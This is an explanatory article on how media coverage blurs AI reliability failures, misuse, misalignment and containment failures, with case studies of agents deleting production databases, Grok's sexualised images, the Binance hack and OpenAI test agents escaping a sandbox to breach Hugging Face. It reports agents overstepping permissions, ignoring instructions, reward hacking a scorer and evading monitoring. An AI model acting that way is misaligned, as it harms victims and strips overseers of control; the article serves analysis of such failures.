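# How Popular Media Merge Different Kinds of AI Failure, and What That Does to Support for Safety Policies

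## What are the different ways an AI system can go wrong?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm because it works badly, because someone uses it to do harm, or because it works well at something its makers did not want. Risk analysts mostly treat these as separate problems with separate remedies. News stories, newsletters and explainers often group them together as cases of AI "going wrong" or "going rogue", so a reader may not learn which one occurred. It is an open question whether grouping them changes which AI laws the public will support, and that question is hard to ask without names for the different kinds of failure.

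### Four terms and the questions that separate them

A reliability failure occurs when a system does its task badly, through error, fabrication or breakdown, and nobody intends harm. For example, a chatbot might cite a court ruling that does not exist. Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses a working system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money.

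A misaligned system is competent, but it pursues an aim, or uses means, that its developer or user did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little human oversight) to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could navigate well, but training had given it a different target from the one the researchers intended.

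In a containment failure, people or their security measures fail to keep the system within its intended limits. One example is an agent that can access a password it should never have had. This kind of failure can occur alongside any of the other three, so it is seldom an alternative explanation to them. The term is also less settled than the others. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has an entry for "sandboxing", which means restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world, but none for containment.

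Three questions separate reliability failure, misuse and misalignment in most cases.

| | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the system do its task competently? | Was its aim or method the intended one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability failure | No | No | Yes |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the person giving the orders |
| Misalignment | No | Yes | No |

Whether a safeguard failed is a further question, and the answer can be yes or no in every row.

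*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses "misalignment" in a different sense, to mean that a system showed traits other than those workers prefer for a task, such as being imaginative when they wanted it to be practical. By that definition, 378 of the 482 task occurrences in the study involved misaligned AI. A journalist who accurately quoted this figure in a story about AI systems with aims of their own would still badly mislead readers.

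### One deleted database

Suppose a company gives an AI coding agent access to its servers and asks it to stop a stream of error alerts, and by morning the customer database is gone.

Perhaps the agent meant to delete a faulty test copy and confused the two names. Nobody wanted the database deleted, and the agent had the right aim but made a mistake, so this is a reliability failure. Or perhaps someone with a stolen login ordered the agent to delete the database, and it did so correctly. This is misuse, and a more accurate agent would have done the same damage. Or perhaps damaged customer records were triggering the alerts, and the agent deleted the records because an empty database raises no alerts. The number of alerts fell to zero, which satisfied the instruction as worded. This is misalignment, of a kind researchers call goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is an imperfect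 stand-in for what the user wanted.

"AI deletes company's database" would be an accurate headline for all of these cases, but the fixes have little in common. Better accuracy would have prevented the mix-up of names, and tighter login security would have stopped the intruder, but neither would stop an agent from reaching its target in a way nobody wanted. Only containment would have saved the database every time, either by denying permission to delete live data or by keeping a backup somewhere the agent could not reach.

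A more realistic version of the example is harder to classify. An attacker does not need a login if the agent reads outside material. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. This looks like misuse because a person intended harm. But the user asked for nothing harmful, and the agent failed at an ordinary part of its job, which is to follow its user rather than any text it comes across.

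Real deletions are even messier. In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the production database (the live one its customers depend on) of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model through the coding tool Cursor. According to Gizmochina, the founder, Jer Crane, was working in a test environment when the login credentials didn't match. The agent searched the company's code, found an access token in a separate file and used it to run a command that deleted a storage volume. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the cloud provider, Railway, let the same command delete the backups too, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

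The PocketOS deletion seems to fit several types of failure. The AI-generated summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task, which would make it a reliability failure. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent ignored instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked, and the use of forbidden means points to misalignment. Both can be true, since an agent can misjudge what a command will affect and also use credentials that nobody gave it. The stray token and the erasable backups add a containment failure. Only misuse does not apply. Much of what the press knows about the case comes from a long post by the founder, who is a party to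 it.

Before the PocketOS case, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a live database in July 2025 while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had a "code and action freeze" in force, which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent could still change them, so a safeguard failed, whatever else went wrong.

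### How experts sort failures

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, wrote that the prevailing approach in the field divided AI risks into two categories: misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. The accident category includes both a self-driving car that misreads the road and a capable system with the wrong aim, so it combined reliability failures and misalignment from early on.

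Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised the division for another reason, which is that it directs attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding structural risks, which arise from the way a technology changes the incentives around it. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

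Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. Commentators at first treated it as a reliability failure and blamed the car's brittle vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched off this safeguard because of market pressure and office politics. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

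Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), started from case records. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew six mechanisms from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive, and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Half of the mechanisms involve intent to harm:

- harm by design, where developers build a system for a harmful purpose;
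- misuse, where users turn a system to harm against its developers' intentions;
- attacks on AI systems, where the harm follows from a cyberattack on the system.

The rest do not:

- AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias;
- failures of human oversight, where the person who should catch an error lets it through;
- integration harm, where a working system does damage because it does not suit its setting.

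Hoffmann's example of integration harm is a Starbucks scheduling tool that served the company's costs well and left staff with unpredictable hours.

Hoffmann's list has no separate category for misalignment. Cases that a safety researcher might call misalignment, such as generative systems that threatened their users, are counted as AI failures, the largest group in the random sample with 89 incidents. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders rarely know which model a harmful product is built on. Hoffmann acknowledges that the categories overlap, since attackers often break into a system in order to misuse it, and intent comes in degrees, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. The counts also over-represent whatever journalists find striking, because the database relies on journalism.

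The *International AI Safety Report* has more official standing. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2026 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunctions" covers both unreliability and loss of control, so experts also group a fabricated legal citation with an AI system that permanently escapes human control.

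Grouping the invented citation with the escaped system makes sense, because Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, and both fit. The line between the two is less clear. They reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and they direct readers to the section on reliability for today's unintended behaviour. Yet in the section on loss of control, they call an early chatbot "misaligned" because it threatened to blackmail and expose a user, which nobody had intended. Hoffmann counts such threats as AI failures. Loss of control is also not the same as misalignment, since a person could instruct a system to undermine human control, which would be misuse.

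*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misalignment from mistakes more sharply, by whether the system knew it was causing harm its developer did not intend. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems at least as capable as the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. If an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, that is a mistake. The paper deliberately uses "knew" in a broad sense, but it is still hard to tell from outside whether a system knew. In the PocketOS case, the answer would depend on whether the agent had identified the volume as live data before deleting it.

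Applying each set of definitions to the imaginary database gives the following result.

| | Agent confuses two names | Intruder orders the deletion | Agent deletes records to silence alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Misuse | Accident |
| Hoffmann | AI failure | Misuse | AI failure |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | Misuse | Misalignment, if the agent knew |

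All four schemes put malicious use by humans in its own category. Only Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from unwanted shortcuts, and they do so because they are choosing defences, and engineers guard against a hostile user differently than against a system with the wrong aims. The two defences can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some approaches could in principle avoid this.

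A report can group types of failure without merging them, if merging means presenting two or more types as one kind of event so that a reader cannot tell which occurred. Bengio and colleagues group unreliability and loss of control under the word "malfunction", but they explain the two on separate pages and warn that their categories are not mutually exclusive. A journalist who uses the word without the sub-headings leaves the reader to guess which type of failure occurred.

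Sometimes the journalist also has to guess which kind of failure occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by the resulting harm (the MIT AI Risk Repository offers one of each), while legal definitions differ again. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 incidents involving AI agents, separates attacks from safety failures that involved no adversary, and flags cases where the agent's causal role is debatable. Developers also revise their explanations. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Anthropic first described a set of its own 2026 incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, then later revised that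 account of the cause. Some of the vagueness in early news reports is therefore honest, and the complaint that they merge different kinds of failure is stronger when the facts were available and the story left them out.

### Framing and agenda setting

Media researchers use the terms "framing" and "agenda setting" to describe what coverage can do with such events. Framing is the choice of details and wording that suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. An article about PocketOS could be headlined "AI agent goes rogue" or "startup leaves powerful access token in a file". The first headline is likely to make readers think about restraining AI, and the second about sloppy security at small companies. Agenda setting is the tendency of audiences to think a subject is more important when it gets more coverage, or more prominent coverage. A newspaper can therefore make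 AI failure seem important to the public without determining how people understand it.

Merging different kinds of failure is mainly a matter of framing, but it can also affect the agenda. If editors group invented citations, voice-cloning scams and disobedient agents under one heading, examples accumulate quickly, and "rogue AI" may seem common because of events in which no system pursued an unintended aim. Loose vocabulary also appears outside newsrooms. In *Oops?*, their introduction to a collection of essays on technological error, Ananny and Hudson (2025) observe that stories of error carry ideas about why something happened, who is at fault and what should be done. They also use "error", "failure", "breakdown" and "glitch" more or less interchangeably, and call this "a conscious compromise".

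## How does news coverage turn different failures into one?

News coverage can usually merge two kinds of failure without making a false statement. It can do so by making the chatbot the subject of a verb, by listing recent mishaps together, or by dropping from the headline a qualification that the article keeps.

### Words that fit any failure

The word "rogue" suggests a system that has turned against the people in charge of it, but journalists apply it much more widely. An early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that imitated the language of the people who talked to it. Within hours Tay was posting inflammatory political opinions and denying historical events, and Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after launch. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by extremists who understood how Tay learned and manipulated it to cause outrage. If that is right,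 this was misuse, and Microsoft had made it easy by releasing a chatbot that imitated anyone who talked to it.

Digital Watch's *Not just bugs* tells the story of Tay in an article about "rogue chatbots", together with four others:

- BlenderBot 3, a Meta prototype from 2022, drew its answers from the internet and produced a tirade about Meta's own chief executive.
- LaMDA, a Google language model, is in the article because an engineer, Blake Lemoine, came to believe it might be sentient, which is not a failure of the system at all.
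- Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in 2023, generated declarations of love and tried to talk users into leaving their partners.
- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic tropes in July 2025.

Sydney is probably the closest of these to misalignment, since it was fluent and persuasive in ways Microsoft did not want. Digital Watch sensibly argues that the episodes reveal more about human design choices than about machine intent. But its list undermines that argument, because someone who remembers only the label and the names will think that five chatbots turned against their developers.

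"Hallucinate" has a similar problem. The same article describes another Meta model, Galactica, as "hallucinating scientific facts". That is a plain reliability failure, but the verb comes from psychiatry and suggests a disturbed mind. "Glitch" has the opposite problem, because it makes any incident sound small and technical, even when it was neither.

### The chatbot that "apologised"

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began replying to women's photos by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the resulting pictures publicly. On 28 December it produced an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign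 group, used a statistical model to estimate the share at 65 percent, counting sexualised imagery of men and children as well.

This was both misuse and a containment failure. People asked for the images, and xAI's safeguards let the requests through. ArcaMax reported that xAI's own acceptable use policy forbade such images of minors. Nothing suggests that Grok was pursuing its own aim. Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, adds that xAI deliberately built Grok to be less restricted than its competitors and had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for suggestive content. If so, the weak safeguards were at least partly a product decision.

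Newsweek ran the headline "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Freezenet's *Mainstream Media Publishes More Misleading Headlines About AI* (2026) collected similar headlines from The Hill, the LA Times and the security company Malwarebytes. All of them use agentive wording, which presents the AI as the one acting. Grok produced the apology only because a user had prompted it to "write a heartfelt apology note". As Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out, another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok generated a note telling anyone who was upset to log off. Neither text is evidence of what anyone at xAI thought or was doing.

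Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, traces how many newsrooms mistook text on Grok's account for a statement from xAI. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Its journalists then apparently took the text on Grok's account for a fuller statement. Other outlets adapted the story because Reuters supplies copy to newsrooms around the world. One Guardian subheading attributed a promise in the text to the company: "xAI says it is working to improve systems after lapses in safeguards". Ball thinks the journalists saw what they expected to see, an official-looking statement from an official-looking account, and admits that Tech Policy Press, which published Ball's article, made the same error.

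An early version of the Reuters story, Mishra and Sriram (2026), *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*, is better than its critics allow. Its second paragraph explains that users uploaded photos and prompted the bot to alter them, and "safeguard lapses" fairly describes half of what went wrong. The story does not quote the apology letter, but it is mistaken about who was speaking, because it treats other text that Grok generated as if it were a statement. Newsweek's headline loses more, because it omits the users and presents Grok as a machine that did something terrible and felt sorry about it.

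The wording also led outlets to report a repair that nobody at xAI had announced. Five days after the supposed admission, Grok was still publishing images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress, at least 90 of them in under five minutes, according to a Wired count quoted by Techdirt. X itself had responded on 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) reports that X held users responsible for their prompts, threatened to suspend accounts and offered no apology for how Grok worked. X was therefore describing the episode purely as misuse, while headlines reported that its chatbot had admitted a safeguard failure.

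Molloy argues that headlines of this kind benefit xAI because the chatbot gets the blame and the executives face no questions. That is plausible, but headlines alone cannot show whom readers blamed, so researchers have had to test this by experiment. Molloy's suggested alternative, "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'", would have been accurate and no less interesting.

Some reporters got it right at the time, and Reuters later changed its headline. In *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, Ars Technica showed Grok's remorseful and defiant statements alongside the prompts that produced them. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) made users the subject of the sentence "People are endlessly prompting Grok".

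Even people who know better find this habit hard to break. Another Ars Technica story, *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), says in its first sentence that Grok "admitted" to generating the images, then explains in its second that a user's request had produced the apology. The habit also appears in AI-generated text. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, says that Grok "generated and publicly shared" the images, while the explanation underneath says that Grok "was used to produce" them, which, unlike the first phrase, allows for a user's role.

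### Explanations that arrive before the facts

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. In the first hours Binance said the attackers might have compromised a software engineer's laptop. It then reported "additional points of breach", and on 3 November it published a long account of a campaign that had begun in June. Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026) describes how Binance's explanation changed. For five days, reporters covered the biggest theft in the industry's history knowing very little about how it had happened.

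News outlets linked the theft to AI. The day after it happened, Fox Business ran Sinkewicz (2026), *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. On 2 November The Next Web published Constantin (2026), *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. The second headline presents the use of AI as fact, but the article says the hackers "may be using AI", and its third paragraph begins, "The use of AI has not been confirmed". The experts behind the claim, interviewed by Bloomberg, inferred it from the complexity and precision of recent attacks. That is weak evidence, since patient and well-funded people can also carry out complex and precise attacks.

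They had been very patient, by Binance's account, which Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out in order:

1. In June an engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored version of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets.
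2. In September someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer through a real job-hunting site. After two fake interviews, the engineer downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer, and the code inside it gave the attackers a way in.
3. On 20 October the attackers used that computer to reach an internal Binance AI tool, and through the tool they compromised two more employees' machines.
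4. One of those machines held a token that allowed its owner to deploy software to live systems. On 29 October the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script. Later that day, over about four minutes, Binance wallets sent the money to addresses the attackers controlled.

This was misuse, or in Hoffmann's scheme an attack on an AI system. The loose token and the reachable tool were containment failures. On this account, the AI tool had no aim of its own, and nobody has reported that it made an error. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the hijacked tool was the one new element, and said of the other steps, "None of it required a model". Segal's company makes a product for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so it has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but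 the description fits Binance's timeline.

Even after Binance had explained the hack, headlines emphasized different causes. The Jerusalem Post wrote in its main headline that hackers had turned "Binance's own internal AI into a weapon". Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed the staff for "vibe coding", which means letting an AI tool write software from loose instructions, because the engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. But Binance had dealt with that infection, and the hackers got in mainly through the fake interview three months later. Muncaster's headline put the interview first. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, named both the human deception and the AI tool in about a dozen words, so even a short headline has room for both.

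Binance's own statements were sometimes unclear. Claims Journal quotes its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, listing "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods. A reader could take this to mean that the thieves used their own AI model, hijacked the company's, or did both.

The most careful report was an early one, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). It described how the thieves moved the money through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions, switching to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Greig reported the view of Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic, that the laundering was probably ordinary automation with people overseeing it, though the article could easily have presented it as the work of an AI agent.

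### AI as the topical suspect

In November 2026, news outlets covered a series of network and service failures as an AI story, although no AI system was known to have failed. Over about a week, outages hit Microsoft's email and workplace tools, JPMorgan Chase's payments, Apple's App Store and a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA). A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.

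*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), lists the causes of the outages separately. Microsoft traced its outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix and said that AI agents were not responsible. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and an internal update at Apple had gone wrong. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

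AI was linked to the failure indirectly, through people patching software. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to "come back up" after this patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA.

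None of the terms for AI failure fits this well. A tool that finds real flaws has competently done what its users intended. The closest match is the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, in which a technology does harm by changing the pressures around it. It is unclear how many of the outages fit even that description. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a report that experts attributed most of them to repairs of flaws AI had found. But the Associated Press cited a named official for that explanation only in the NSA's case, and Microsoft had not explained what its network fix was for.

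The headlines varied in how much of this they kept. "AI-driven outages" in Mathis's title suggests that AI systems caused the breakdowns, perhaps by running something badly. Mathis's article calls AI the "chief suspect" but adds that it may have acted "in unexpected fashion", and quotes the view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". The New York Times' headline *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026), as printed by a newspaper in Oman, makes AI the direct cause of future outages. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, put the suspicion in brackets with a question mark, above a line saying that the outages were not attacks. The word "Indirectly" in Barmann's title, *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (2026), makes its account of the relationship correct.

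Some of the merging here also came from lists. The Associated Press report opens with inaccessible inboxes, banking delays and grounded aeroplanes, then mentions fears that "such disruptions" could be the new normal. When Grantham-Philips and colleagues updated it a few days later, they added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system to the opening, which now presented a break-in by hostile people and a bad software update as examples of the same trend. The body of the article still distinguished accidents from attacks, but a reader who stopped after the first two paragraphs could not have told them apart.

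The outages became a political issue within days. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called them a "wake-up call" and said that every day seemed to bring another reminder that AI was advancing faster than people could manage it. In the same statement, he said there was good reason to think the disruptions were side effects of attempts to make systems safer. Both remarks are defensible, but the first suggests a need to control AI, while the second suggests a need to test security patches better.

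### Misalignment told as a glitch

In all these cases, the coverage made AI seem more wilful, or more central, than the facts supported. Merging can also have the opposite effect, when behaviour that a safety researcher would want to investigate as misalignment is presented to the public as a technical hiccup. Good examples of this are harder to find, partly because often only the company can say what happened inside its system.

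Coverage of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 may be an example of this merging. The company said the root cause was "an update to a code path" that was independent of the underlying language model. NewsNation quoted this explanation under a headline that attributed the apology to Grok. Musk called the problem a filtering failure, according to Digital Watch. TheBlaze combined two descriptions of the failure, writing that Grok "lashed out" and "went off the rails", which sounds like a tantrum, and that the remedy was to remove some "deprecated code", which sounds like routine maintenance.

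The code explanation may well be true, but it does not establish which type of failure this was. By the company's account, the update had made Grok "susceptible" to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. A system that fluently echoes extremists, when its developer says it wanted helpful and truthful answers, is working competently towards something its developer did not intend. A faulty update can give a system the wrong target. The imaginary agent that deleted customer records to silence its alerts could also have had a bug in its instructions, and it would still have been misaligned. But if the update simply fed Grok bad material and Grok handled it badly, "reliability failure" is the better name. The public explanation does not include enough detail to tell which happened.

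Microsoft blamed attackers for Tay, X blamed users for the sexualised images, and xAI blamed a code path for the antisemitic posts. Any of these explanations may be correct, but all of them place the fault somewhere other than the model or the decision to release it. Anthropic changed its account of its own 2026 incidents, which shows why reporters should treat a first explanation as provisional. A reporter who had called those incidents a glitch on the first day would have had to correct the story.

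## What did the coverage of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident merge?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public explanation changed twice. For five days the break-in looked like the work of unknown criminals. Then news outlets reported it as AI "going rogue". Five weeks later, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published long accounts, so readers can now check the early coverage against them.

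### From a spreadsheet to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It intended the agents to stay off the internet and work separately from one another.

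Agents at OpenAI had been trying to get round such limits for two months. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an attempt on 8 May, when an agent in a training run could not open files it needed for a spreadsheet and tried to get round its network restrictions. Within days, agents were leaving one another notes in a piece of shared software, and in late May an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

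Over the next week, agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet and then entered parts of Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, and worked from records OpenAI gave them.

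Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers throughout to an "attacker" and mentions a report to law enforcement. The company did not know which model was behind the intrusion. It incorrectly suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anybody can download.

At first, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible either. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

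In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken in to get the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the operation could not have improved their scores. Reporters in July could not have known this, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, corrected its earlier accounts once it came out.

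### Three strands

The incident was misalignment by the three questions that separate the types of failure. Nobody at OpenAI intended harm to Hugging Face, the agents were very competent, and they used means that OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, calls the actions "misaligned" and identifies a primary driver as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Impossible tasks made the reward hacking worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had rewarded some of them for similar shortcuts.

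The agents' written reasoning also suggests that they acted knowingly, which is how Shah and colleagues tell misalignment from a mistake. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then added "Yet goal solution". The attack is therefore hard to describe as an honest mistake. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, though, and a better-informed group might have stopped days earlier.

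The containment failure is just as well documented. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be too optimistic, because the estimate is for the monitoring system as it stood in August, after OpenAI had learned what to look for. The missed warnings are harder to dispute, since staff had seen unauthorised internet access in late May and had traced an alert to this test in June.

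Misuse turned out not to be part of the incident, since no person ordered the attack. From Hugging Face's side, however, it looked like a crime, with stolen credentials and an intruder moving from system to system over a weekend. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, wrote of "attackers" who had used an AI agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) ended with a warning about nation-state hackers and cybercriminals. These were reasonable readings of what Hugging Face had published.

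In the same article, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. If OpenAI had not come forward, supporters of a ban could have cited the break-in, because Hugging Face had named an open-weight model as one of two possibilities. In fact, closed models running inside OpenAI had carried out the break-in, and a ban on open models would not have applied to them.

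### What the first reports left out

On the day of OpenAI's statement, Reuters published its first report, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026), which opened by saying that, according to OpenAI, an agent "went rogue during a security test". The German broadcaster DW followed with *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* also attributed the claim to the company's blog post. But the word "rogue" does not appear in that post. Journalists chose it, and attributing it to OpenAI made it look like the company's own admission.

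Critics then blamed OpenAI for the phrase "going rogue". In an Associated Press story, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools said that presenting the AI as acting on its own deflected some of the criticism from the company. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that the framing might have been meant to make people less clear about what AI can do. Their criticism fits OpenAI's statement, which repeatedly makes the models the subject of active verbs, but OpenAI was the wrong target for criticism of the word "rogue" itself.

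The first reports differed in which facts they included, all of which were in OpenAI's post.

| | "Rogue" in the headline | The models were trying to pass a test | OpenAI had reduced the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satter, Reuters, 21 July | Yes | Yes | No |
| Axios, 21 July | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fatimah, DW, 22 July | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nolan, Fortune, 22 July | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of the articles said that the models were trying to pass a test, so anyone who read past the headline could learn that the AI had not invented its own agenda. Satter says this in the second sentence but omits that it was a hacking test. "Security test" could equally mean a test of OpenAI's defences, which would make the hacking seem unprompted.

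Reuters and DW also left out the deliberate reduction in safeguards, a more serious omission. Without that fact, a reader would assume that the models had beaten the protections that ship with ChatGPT. The fact was available on the first day, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) included it and did not use "rogue" in its headline.

Both reports covered containment at least partly. They said that the agent had escaped from a controlled environment, and Satter quoted the security executive Katie Moussouris, who said that laboratories and government evaluators had no adequate way to contain such systems, monitor them or warn the victims. Moussouris also compared the models to "the world's cleverest octopus escape artists", which emphasizes the models' skill and says little about how they were contained. No outlet could have reported the alert of 27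 June, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it.

The clearest merging comes at the end of Fatimah's article. Under the subheading "AI cybersecurity problems", it moves from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, which Anthropic had withdrawn in June over fears that they would help "hackers and other bad actors". The danger with OpenAI's models was what they did without orders, while the fear about Anthropic's was what people might order them to do. A later Reuters version, *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), tied the incident to "the security threat experts long feared". That phrase could mean either AI-assisted crime, which some experts had long feared, or AI that escapes control, which others had.

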